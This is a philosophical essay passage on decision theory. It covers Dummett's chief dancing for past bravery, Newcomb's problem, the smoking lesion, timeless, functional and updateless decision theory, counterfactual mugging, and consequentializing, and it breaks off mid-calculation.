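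One objection to the prayer is that the son has either drowned or survived, so praying is useless in the first case and superfluous in the second. Dummett noticed that people in London had argued in the same way during the bombing that there was no point in going to the shelter, since a bomb was either going to kill you or it wasn't. This overlooks the possibility that someone who survives does so because of the shelter. Dummett thought that anyone who rejects the argument about bombs needs some further reason to accept it about prayer.

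His main example does not involve God. Every second year the young men of a tribe go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days returning, and observers who went with them report to the chief on whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over after the fourth. His evidence that the last two days of dancing matter is that a previous chief danced for only four days each time, with disastrous results, and that on the two occasions when he himself fell ill after four days, the men turned out to have been cowards.

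The chief reasons that his dancing is correlated with the men's earlier bravery and that he can dance if he chooses. He concludes that he can, by dancing, make it more probable that they were brave. An evidentialist would reason the same way, but the chief also believes that his dancing causes the bravery.

Dummett then imagined challenging the chief to dance after the observers have reported cowardice. If he dances and the men really were cowards, this counts against the correlation. If he inexplicably can't move his legs, then dancing isn't fully in his power, and he should say that he tries to dance in order to find out whether the men were brave. But he might also dance and later learn that the observers had lied. If this happened often enough, he could go on believing both in the correlation and in his power to dance, but he would have to give up the belief that he can know what happened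 on the hunt independently of whether he intends to dance. He might then come to treat his own dancing as a reason to distrust the observers.

According to Dummett, nobody can hold all three of these beliefs: that an act makes an earlier event more probable, that the act is in one's power, and that one can know whether the event happened independently of one's intention to act. People readily give up the third belief for many future events. For example, I can't know whether I will be in the shelter tonight independently of whether I intend to go. They almost never give it up for past events, and Dummett suggested that this may be part of what they mean by saying that nobody can change the past. He could find no argument that would force the chief to keep the third belief. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is no more problematic than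 bringing about the future, but denies that it makes sense only if the agent's knowledge is limited.

The contestant in Newcomb's problem seems to fail Dummett's test, because she could learn what is in the opaque box by looking, whatever she intended to do. If she is an evidentialist, she can reply that she needs only a correlation among people who choose without having looked. Dummett didn't allow the chief a similar reply, that his dances work only while he is ignorant of the result, because he thought this would make the chief's causal beliefs too unlike ours to teach us anything. That objection doesn't apply to the evidentialist, because she doesn't claim that her choice has any effect on the box.

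Her case for one-boxing then depends on her ignorance. Once she has seen into the opaque box, taking only that box is no longer evidence about its contents, and under EDT she should take both. She can foresee this, and she knows that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. So if someone were about to show her the contents, she would pay to prevent it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts the price at £500 in its version of the problem and credits the point to Brian Skyrms (1982). This result is awkward for EDT because the theory is supposed to let evidence guide choice.

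### The smoker and the gene

Newcomb's problem is artificial, so critics of EDT often use a medical case instead. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies suggested in the 1950s that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the version philosophers call the smoking lesion, a lesion replaces the gene. Suppose a smoker believes the companies' story and has these values.

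| | Gets cancer | Doesn't get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −9 | 1 |
| Doesn't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Suppose also that her credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Then

Des(smoking) = 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7

Des(not smoking) = 0.2 · (−10) + 0.8 · 0 = −2.

Under EDT, it seems she should stop. Yet she is certain that smoking does her no harm, and she is better off by 1 if she smokes, whether or not she has the gene. The objection is again that EDT recommends managing the news, but here giving up a pleasure looks more obviously pointless than leaving $1,000 in a box.

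Evidentialists usually reply with the tickle defense, which Eells developed in 1982. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the smoker can check for this craving, or "tickle", before she decides. She then already has the evidence about the gene that smoking would have given her. Suppose a strong craving makes her 80% confident that she will get cancer, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is still worth −7, but not smoking is now worth 0.8 · (−10) = −8. If she feels no craving and her credence in cancer is 0.2 either way, smoking is worth −1 and not smoking is worth −2. In both cases she should smoke, as CDT recommends.

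The defense works only if the agent can feel the tickle and it carries all the relevant information. But the gene might also affect how people weigh up a craving once they have it, in a way they can't detect. Two people with the same craving might then decide differently because only one has the gene, so the decision would still be evidence of the gene. Critics can stipulate a case like this. An evidentialist may answer that it is unrealistic, but she can't say that EDT agrees with the causalist about it. *Choice and Action*, a dissertation in defense of Jeffrey's theory, also rejects tickle defenses.

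The same reasoning also threatens one-boxing. If the contestant could detect in herself whatever the oracle relied on, her choice would give her no further evidence about the box, and under EDT she should take both. Jeffrey himself came to require something similar with his criterion of ratifiability, under which the contestant evaluates her options on the assumption that she has already decided on one of them (Vassend 2022, *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*). Suppose she has decided to take one box, and the oracle predicted her decision rather than any last-minute slip. The box is then probably full whether or not she carries out the decision, so carrying it out costs her $1,000. If she has instead decided to take both boxes, carrying out that decision is still her best option. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and to take one box therefore has to show that introspection removes the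 correlation in the smoking case but not in the box case.

### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend's own objection uses an everyday case, without oracles or genes. Someone's computer usually works well but sometimes freezes. She doesn't know how to fix it, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how it runs and tinkering with it will probably make it worse. Vassend argues that an evidentialist can't accept both of these claims.

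In EDT, the natural way to express "leaving it alone won't change how it runs" is that the computer is as likely to work given that she leaves it alone as it is overall. But the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each thing she might do, weighted by how likely she is to do it. If leaving it alone gives the average and tinkering gives less, the average must be lower than itself, a contradiction.

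An older objection to Jeffrey's theory was that agents have no meaningful probabilities for their own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued for it in 1991, and Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Vassend's proof avoids this dispute because it requires only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's acts would be consistent with the rest of her beliefs.

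Suppose, for example, that the computer has a 2/3 chance of getting through the week without failing if she leaves it alone, and a 1/3 chance if she tinkers with it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will tinker, her overall probability that it gets through the week is 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 1/3, or about 0.63. Learning that she will leave it alone is slightly good news, because it rules out her making things worse and so raises this probability to about 0.67.

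EDT therefore still gives the right advice, since 0.67 is higher than 0.33. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can say this but thinks it has a drawback. The evidentialist can no longer simply set her overall probability to match the computer's record, because that probability now depends on what she expects herself to do. A causalist can think about the computer by itself and then ask what interfering would change.

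The drawbacks seem modest. An evidentialist can use the record to set the probability that the computer works given that she leaves it alone, since nobody tinkered with it during the recorded weeks. She does lose a simple way of saying that an act makes no difference, and she has to accept that her opinions about the computer are connected to her opinions about herself. On Ahmed's view they should be, because she is part of the world she is thinking about.

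### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, treat this entanglement as an advantage. Most theories of reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from rewards, keep the agent's policy separate from its environment. The paper's "embedded" agents instead have beliefs about entire universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions and observations. An agent's action can then be evidence about what other agents will do.

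Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect such evidence. Agents may share an origin, as when developers build several AI systems from the same base model or organisms share genes. They may also arrive separately at similar solutions to the same task. Both kinds of similarity make a universe simpler to describe, because a description of one agent partly describes the other. An agent that initially gives simpler universes a higher probability will therefore expect some similarity between itself and the rest of its universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove a version of this claim.

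The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to confess. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a suspect who confesses gets five years in prison if her partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner stays silent. Confessing is better for her whatever the partner does. But if she is 80% confident that the partner will choose as she does, she should expect four years if she confesses (0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 0) and 2.4 years if she stays silent (0.2 · 8 + 0.8 · 1). EDT therefore recommends staying silent. When the players are two identical copies of an AI agent, their choices are perfectly correlated. Meulemans and colleagues hold that each copy should cooperate, since it can correctly expect the other to do the same.

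Their strongest evidence is that, where agents really are similar, those that take the similarity into account predict one another better on average than those that don't. This is a good reason to have the coupled beliefs, but a causalist can have them too. She can be certain that her copy will do whatever she does and still defect, because her choice doesn't influence the copy's and defecting is better for her whatever the copy does. Accurate self-prediction leads an agent to cooperate only if the agent already counts what an act indicates as a reason for doing it.

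## The timeless and updateless view of choosing a procedure's output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks CDT is wrong to recommend defecting against an exact copy, because an agent can get the copy to do anything by doing it too. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure, which extends this reasoning from copies to predictions.

### Two copies of one program

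Carlsmith's example is a prisoner's dilemma for a deterministic AI system, whose code and inputs together determine everything it does. The system wants money for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities make a perfect copy, put it far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

Taking the $1,000 leaves the agent richer whatever the copy does, so under CDT the agent should defect. Depending on the two choices, the agent ends up with $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. These are the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the contents of the opaque box.

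Carlsmith objects that two of these outcomes can't happen. Both systems run the same code on the same inputs, so they will both cooperate or both defect unless a computer malfunctions. Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident that its copy will defect. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. But an agent that cooperates shouldn't expect $10,000. Its copy will cooperate too, so the agent will receive $1 million.

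He also imagines a whiteboard in each room. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards different, it would fail. Carlsmith concludes that the agent and its copy each control what the other does, in the sense that matters for choice, although no signal passes between them. He distinguishes this from changing what the other does, because the copy's board never shows one thing and then, as a result of the agent's decision, another. But in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either, and people still decide what to do.

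A causalist can reply that "control" is the wrong word for a relation that runs equally in both directions. If the agent controls its copy, the copy also controls the agent, and neither is the source of what they both do. Carlsmith accepts the symmetry but doesn't think it makes either less free. He convincingly objects that CDT makes the agent compare amounts of money it could never receive. As he acknowledges, this doesn't establish which theory should replace CDT, and an evidentialist would cooperate too. A timeless theory that differs from EDT needs to explain why a copy's choice should count when some other correlated facts should not.

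### An output without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, offered such an explanation in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), where he summarized his theory as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". This output includes what every other instance or simulation of the computation produces.

Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean a fully specified calculation, such as 678 × 987. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, which gives different results for different inputs, but 678 × 987 has a single result, 669,186. Every machine that performs the calculation correctly gets that result, which was the same before anyone built a calculator. Yudkowsky treats a decision the same way. Given exact beliefs and goals, an exact procedure for choosing selects one act. If an oracle works through the procedure correctly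 on Monday and the agent does the same on Tuesday, they get the same answer.

The theory is called timeless because the agent considers itself to be choosing the result of a computation, which has no date. The name doesn't imply that time is unreal or that events have no order. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction still comes before the choice, and nothing travels back to alter it. The theory also doesn't require computations to exist in a separate realm. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) warned against imagining that an abstract calculation physically acts on the world. He included the outputs of computations in his diagrams because he thought leaving them out would lead to bad predictions.

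### Intervening on the output

The diagrams are causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A standard rule for such graphs is that if neither of two events influences the other, someone who knows everything about the causes of both learns nothing about one from observing the other. Yudkowsky found an exception. Suppose a factory makes two calculators and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. Someone inspects both completely and sees that each is about to compute 678 × 987. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks these equally likely.

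According to a graph that includes only physical causes, the two displays should now be independent. There would be a 25% chance that the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, and a ticket paying $100 if this happened would be worth $25. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody sensible would pay ten cents for it. The displays will match, because the only unknown is the answer to a single multiplication. He therefore adds a node to the graph for the product, with arrows to both displays.

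He then treats the agent's own decision in the same way. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for analyzing causal graphs, one finds the effects of an act by deleting the arrows that lead into it, setting the act by hand, and following the arrows that lead out. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows out of the act lead to the contestant's winnings but not to the oracle's prediction, so a contestant using this method takes both boxes. In TDT, the agent instead sets the node for the output of the computation it is running. Arrows from this node lead to the act and also to the prediction, because the oracle has worked out what the computation would produce.

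Written with the counterfactuals that Gibbard and Harper used, the value of an act becomes

U(A) = Σ P(this computation yields A □→ O) · v(O).

TDT's formula replaces "I do A" in the causal formula with "this computation yields A" and changes nothing else. For the contestant with the 99% oracle, the two acts get the same values as under EDT. The timeless part is in the supposition function rather than in the agent's preferences, so an agent can follow TDT while caring only about money.

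Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later version of the same idea. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. They call the relation between the function and the events that follow from it "subjunctive dependence". Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 subjunctively depend on the same function, whether or not one influences the other. The dependence can be imperfect. If one calculator shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, though a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the circuits. The same imperfect dependence holds between the contestant and an oracle with a good but fallible model of her.

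### Predictors and lesions

The timeless theories and EDT agree so far, but they disagree about the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent values smoking at 1,000 and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000. Of people with the lesion, 99% get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. As in Newcomb's problem, something the agent can't causally influence determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure 1,000.

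Under CDT she should take the 1,000 both times, and under EDT, without the tickle defense, she should refuse it both times. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should smoke but take only one box. When she imagines her decision function producing a different output, she also imagines a different prediction, because the oracle bases its prediction on a model of that function. The lesion stays the same because no part of it computes her decision.

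They support the distinction with a test that a causalist can accept. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet the oracle has reason to bind herself in advance to take one box. She has no reason to bind herself never to smoke, because that would not change her risk of cancer. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to choice. A causalist will answer that they differ only until the prediction is made. That is consistent, but it means that the contestant would pay on Monday to bind herself to an act she considers a mistake on Tuesday, although she learns nothing in between.

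Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people chew gum and gives them throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of them, compared with 8% and 11% among people without it. An evidentialist may wish she had avoided gum, since she would then probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky thinks this is the same kind of mistake as betting that two calculators will disagree. If everyone with the gene decides by the same computation as she does, then in a world where that computation yielded "avoid gum", they would all avoid it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and she would still have the gene but be more likely to die.

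A functional decision theorist therefore needs to know how the oracle works, not just that it is right 99% of the time. If it works by modeling her reasoning, she should take one box. If it only checks for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, the case is like the lesion, and she should take both. An evidentialist doesn't have to ask how the oracle works, unless she accepts something like the tickle defense.

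### What if the procedure gave another answer?

A deterministic procedure has only one possible output in a given situation, so an agent that compares two outputs is imagining at least one logical impossibility. Yudkowsky admits this, but he thinks the causal agent's position is worse. The causal agent imagines taking only one box while the oracle's perfect simulation of it takes two, even though it could already recognize this as impossible. A timeless agent doesn't know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible until it finishes deciding.

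Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless agent can test its expectations by trying the other option. A causal agent that usually takes both boxes may think that the opaque box would be empty even if it took only one. But if it tried this once, the oracle would have foreseen the experiment, so the box would be full. Yudkowsky grants that a causalist could reply that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the oracle, to press the button for a single box. The box would then be empty, as the causal agent expected. Each side has proposed a test that its own theory passes, so testing doesn't settle which way of imagining the other option is right. It does show that a causal agent's expectations about one-boxing would be wrong whenever it actually decided to one-box.

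Causalists say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair because the oracle pays for a predicted choice, regardless of the reasoning behind it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

The restriction to rewards for choices matters. Yudkowsky argues that a causal or evidential agent able to rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless one in a large class of problems. A reader gave an exception in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Someone submits a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma against timeless players. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The timeless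 players know what program was submitted, but each thinks it equally likely that its opponent is that program or another timeless player. If the submitted program is causal, a timeless player can expect 2.5 from cooperating, since half of its possible opponents would cooperate too. It can expect only 1 from defecting, since every possible opponent would then defect. It therefore cooperates, and the causal program defects and gets 6. A timeless program in its place would have got 5.

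Yudkowsky answered that his claim covers only problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides, whereas these players respond to how the submitted program works. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes many interactions between agents that can inspect each other's reasoning.

### Worlds as programs

The best-known updateless theory, later named updateless decision theory (UDT), came from the same discussions. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates its first full statement to August 13, 2009, when Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, an online forum. Dai began by asking the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The theory is meant to determine what S should be.

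Dai asked what follows from S returning Y on input X instead of some other output, Z. Most directly, any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives Y and continues from there. Someone who knows the rest of the program can trace how its run would differ with Z. Dai called these differences computational consequences. There are also logical consequences for programs that don't contain S. Such a program might call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. An oracle's model of an agent is a subroutine of this kind.

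He then treated the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, and so on. Each can run differently depending on what S returns, and the complete record of one run is called an execution history. The agent's preferences are a function U that assigns a number to every possible vector ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where each Eᵢ is an execution history of Pᵢ.

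U therefore plays the role that v has played so far, except that it ranks combinations of world-histories rather than single ones. Each combination specifies how every world that might be the actual one would go. An agent can have preferences about what happens in a world that it knows is not its own. Dai suggested, as a default, that the agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, in case they all exist.

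The remaining component is what Dai called a "mathematical intuition". The agent usually can't work out exactly how each program would run if S returned Y, so it needs a way to assign probabilities to the possible vectors. Dai assumed the agent has a subroutine for this and left open the problem of how it works. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the mathematical intuition as a function M. For an input X, an output Y and a vector E, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For any given X and Y, the probabilities of all the possible vectors add up to 1.

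On receiving X, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible output,

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all the vectors. It returns the output for which this is highest. The formula has the same form as Elga's general one for acts, with U in place of the value function and M in place of the supposition function.

The formula has no step in which the agent sees X and then discards the worlds where it would have seen something else. Dai observed that such worlds often drop out of the calculation anyway, and illustrated this with an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red. The agent wants the highest average score, where the score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn.

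Suppose the first ball is red, so the agent's input is "red". Its answer to this input affects its score only in the orderings that start with a red ball, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The answer with the best average score is therefore 4/9, the same answer an agent would give after updating on the first draw. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red, and the predictions went from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8. An updateless agent can therefore appear to learn from evidence in the usual way. This agreement depends on the agent's answer to an input having no effect in worlds where it receives a different input.

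### From outputs to policies

Dai later found a flaw in this version, now called UDT1. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One receives input 1, the other receives input 2, and each must return A or B. Both value the outcome at 20 if their outputs differ and 0 if they match.

On receiving 1, a UDT1 agent compares A with B. Which is better depends on what its copy will return on receiving 2, and the copy has the same difficulty. The situation is symmetrical, so the agent may well find the two outputs equally good. If both copies break ties alphabetically, they both return A and get nothing. A UDT1 agent could succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to include the right expectation about the other copy, but the theory doesn't explain where that expectation would come from.

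The improved version, UDT1.1, evaluates policies, each of which is here a function f from inputs to outputs. McAllister changes the mathematical intuition to match, so that M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm followed f. The agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every policy, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X) when it receives X. Since the calculation of f* doesn't use the input, both copies go through it in exactly the same way. In this game there are four policies.

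| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies only need to break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first policy on the list. One copy then returns A and the other returns B.

The repair fixes a coordination failure between copies that receive different inputs. It doesn't help an agent coordinate with players who reason differently or want other things, because they won't be calculating the same f*. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, FDT does not include this change. The entry also reports that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's causal graphs and hopes for an account closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its output while still uncertain about logical facts. UDT's formulas are compatible with either approach because they leave M unspecified.

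### Counterfactual mugging

In the urn and in the coordination game, the agent never has to accept a loss in the world it knows to be actual. It does in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, a highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent knows all this. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money. (LessWrong's entry on the problem has the two sides of the coin the other way round.)

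In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and values each dollar equally. Omega's prediction happens inside the tails world, where a subroutine works out what S would return on the input "heads". If the prediction is always correct, the agent's final balances are as follows.

| Output on "heads" | Final balance if heads | Final balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
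| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing under the probabilities the agent had before the toss, so a UDT agent pays. UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree here because Omega asks for money after only one of the two inputs.

Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts payment with probability p when the agent would pay and probability r when the agent would refuse, then paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r. Paying is better as long as p is more than one percentage point higher than r, which is true of any predictor that is right more than 50.5% of the time in both cases.

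According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should refuse under both CDT and EDT. A causal agent can't influence anything in the tails world by paying. An evidential agent has seen the coin land heads, so it gives the tails world zero probability and disregards what paying would indicate about Omega's prediction there. The wiki describes TDT's answer as undefined. If a TDT agent also discards the tails world on seeing heads, it should refuse too, even though it treats its choice as fixing Omega's prediction. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem his theory left open.

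*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024) describes the updateless approach as following the policy that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. A causal agent that could bind itself before Omega made its prediction would also commit to paying. The updateless agent pays without having bound itself, even if it first hears of Omega after the toss. Critics object that it gives away $100 in the only world there is, for the sake of a world it knows did not come about. The agent still knows that the coin landed heads, since it is responding to that input.

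### Which part of the theory makes the agent pay

The agent pays although its preferences are quite ordinary. Dai pointed out that if an agent's preferences about what happens in one program don't depend on what happens in another, U takes a simple form. It is a weighted sum, with a probability for each program and a utility for each program's history. Preferences of this kind are separable. In counterfactual mugging, with E₁ for the heads world and E₂ for the tails world, they are

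U(⟨E₁, E₂⟩) = ½ · (balance in E₁) + ½ · (balance in E₂).

U depends only on the final balances. It has no term for Omega, the prediction or the act of paying, so under this U the agent doesn't value paying for its own sake, although another utility function could describe it that way. The past matters to the agent only through those balances.

The theory differs from CDT and EDT in two other respects, and changing either one makes the agent refuse. First, M connects Omega's prediction with the agent's output. If M kept the probability of a favorable prediction fixed at p whatever the agent did, as a causal supposition function would, then paying would be worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing 100 + 5,000p. Refusing would be better by $50, half of the $100 at stake, because the agent would still give the heads world a weight of one half.

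The second is that the weights in U stay at one half after the agent sees the coin. If M is as Dai intended, but the agent moves all the weight to the heads world on receiving the input "heads", then paying is worth 0 and refusing is worth 100. The table shows all four combinations.

| | M connects the prediction with the output | M holds the prediction fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay at ½ and ½ | Pays (5,050 against 100) | Refuses (better by 50) |
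| All weight moves to heads | Refuses (100 against 0) | Refuses (100 against 0) |

So with separable preferences, the agent pays only if it both treats its output as fixing the prediction and does not update. The weights are slightly ambiguous, because they behave like prior probabilities, and Dai called them a probability distribution, but formally they are part of U. An agent with this U might never update its beliefs, or it might still care equally about the two worlds after learning which one is actual. The calculation is the same under both interpretations.

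U can also take forms that no weighted sum can reproduce. An agent might care only about the world in which it ends up poorest, so that the value of a vector is the lower of its two balances. How much it values another $100 in the heads world then depends on how much it has in the tails world, so its preferences are not separable. Paying Omega gives it $0 and $10,100, which has a value of 0, while refusing gives it $100 in both worlds, which has a value of 100. It therefore refuses, even though it uses the same M as the agent that pays and neither agent updates.

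## Can a timeless choice be written into the preferences themselves?

An agent can pay Omega without being updateless if it prefers histories in which it hands over the $100. Such an agent can follow CDT, update on everything it sees, and give no weight to the world where the coin landed tails. The deflationary view of timeless choice generalizes from this case and holds that, whatever a timeless or updateless theory recommends, some ranking of histories would lead a causal agent to do the same.

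In one sense, a timeless choice can certainly be written into the preferences. We can list what the agent is to do in every situation it could face, where a situation includes everything the agent has observed, and give a history the value 1 if the agent's present act is the one listed for its situation and 0 if it isn't. Every history gets a value, because a history includes what the agent saw and did. Supposing an act always means giving that act probability 1, so the listed act has an expected value of 1 and every other act has an expected value of 0, whichever supposition function the agent uses. If "take only the opaque box" is listed for the contestant in Newcomb's problem, the contestant should take only that box under both CDT and EDT, regardless of the million dollars.

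The recipe also works for a list on which she takes both boxes on Mondays and one box on other days, so the existence of a suitable ranking is no evidence that the choices on the list are sensible. It also leaves open whether anyone could have those preferences, and whether they would explain the choices or merely record them.

### Doing the right thing in the only world there is

On one reading of UDT, a timeless choice can be written into the preferences themselves. Someone who builds an agent before the coin toss, and will receive whatever it earns, has an obvious reason to make it updateless. It is harder to imagine the agent's own reason for giving up the money.

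The agent might regard all possible worlds as equally real and believe it is acting in all of them at once. Or it might think that only one world is actual but still care about the others, by an amount that never changes. On the third interpretation, the agent is a deontologist, meaning someone who judges an act by whether it is right rather than by its results. It cares about only one small part of the actual world, namely whether its act maximizes a function that its builder gave it. That function still contains the builder's probabilities, but the agent now treats them as numbers in a calculation that defines the right act rather than as opinions about what might be the case.

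By its own standards, this agent loses nothing when it pays Omega $100, because all it wanted was to do the right thing, and it has done so. In a "true" counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the agent to give up some of whatever it ultimately cares about, instead of money. The deontologist agent can't do this, because whichever act maximizes the function also gives the agent everything it values.

The deontologist reading aims only to make the agent's behavior easier to imagine, and it does, but it removes the sacrifice by definition. An observer could describe any agent as caring only about following its own procedure. An agent that always takes the first option on offer would then be a deontologist whose one duty is to take the first option. But we can just as easily imagine that agent being delighted when the first option happens to contain a million dollars. The way an agent chooses may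 not reflect what it is glad of, and the deontologist reading assumes that in UDT it does. The reading also applies only when the agent's preferences are separable, because otherwise the function contains no probabilities to reinterpret.

### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers have argued about the same maneuver since at least the 1990s. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. This seems to conflict with many common moral opinions, such as that it is wrong to kill one person even to prevent two other killings. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) explains how to remove the conflict. The consequentialist takes whatever a rival moral theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right, and treats it as relevant to how outcomes rank. The resulting theory is consequentialist in form and gives the same verdicts as its rival.

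The ranking can't treat all killings alike, though, because one killing that prevented two would then still come out best. An outcome in which I kill must rank lower for me than one in which two other people do. The ranking must also rule out my killing now to prevent myself from killing twice later, so it has to give special weight to what I do now. A review of the anthology *Consequentialism: New Directions, New Problems* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces this agent-centered and time-centered account of outcomes to an influential 1993 article by Jamie Dreier.

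The recipe for encoding choices needs the same feature. It gives value only to the agent's present act being on the list. If it counted the listed acts over a lifetime, the agent might depart from the list today to follow it more often next year. But if only the present act counts, the agent has one value function today and another tomorrow, which departs from the original idea of an agent with a single settled view of how all of history should go.

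Philosophers disagree about how much the maneuver can cover. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder quotes Dreier's thesis that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist view that agrees with it about every act. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) points out that consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory had such an equivalent. He defines maximizing the good precisely and argues that several sorts of theory don't fit the definition. For example, some theories allow tragic dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong. But a maximizing theory always permits something when there are finitely many outcomes, because at least one of them is not beaten by any other. Choices are easier to encode than moral verdicts in this respect, because even someone in a tragic dilemma ends up doing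 something.

Schroeder thinks it is more important to ask whether anyone *should* consequentialize a theory, assuming it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentializing, with different motives, and warns that an objection to one may not apply to the others. Motives matter for timeless choice too. Any ranking that fits an agent's behavior may be enough to predict it, but we can't use the ranking to decide whether the agent is right to pay Omega, because we need to know which choices are correct before we can construct it. Even if an updateless agent with ordinary tastes behaves like a causal agent with strange ones, the equivalence is symmetric, so it doesn't show which description is more basic.

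### Which worlds become real

Two writers on AI safety disagreed in an online exchange about how much an agent's preferences include. One held that people have desires, which may or may not be limited to the future, and use a separate decision theory to work out how to fulfil them. The other replied that preferences are over whole worlds, and that a decision influences which worlds become real and which stay counterfactual. On this second view, asking what an agent prefers already means asking which worlds it would like to make real.

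The second writer's example was Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveler whom a driver rescues only because she predicts he will pay her once they reach town. When he decides in town whether to pay, he has a preference about whether she rescued him, and his decision seems to bear on that even though it is in the past.

The example doesn't show that preferences are what matter here. The traveler would rather live in a history in which she rescued him, but so would any causalist in his place. Treating the rescue as dependent on his payment could lead him to pay, and that dependence belongs to the supposition function. Similarly, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about which world they would most like to be real and still disagree about what to do.

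The first writer seems right that the two topics are distinct. But the writer also granted that a utility function can include anything, so calling an agent a utility maximizer implies nothing about its behavior unless one also restricts the function. This makes the distinction hard to use. If some set of desires fits an agent's behavior under every decision theory, nobody can tell from that behavior how much is due to its desires and how much to its decision theory. One has to say in advance what sort of thing it could desire. Counterfactual mugging shows how strange the desires become otherwise.

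### How strong a taste for paying would have to be

After seeing heads, an agent that updates expects to have $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses. Suppose it adds a bonus b to the value of any history in which it pays Omega on request. Then

U(pay) = 0 + b

U(refuse) = 100.

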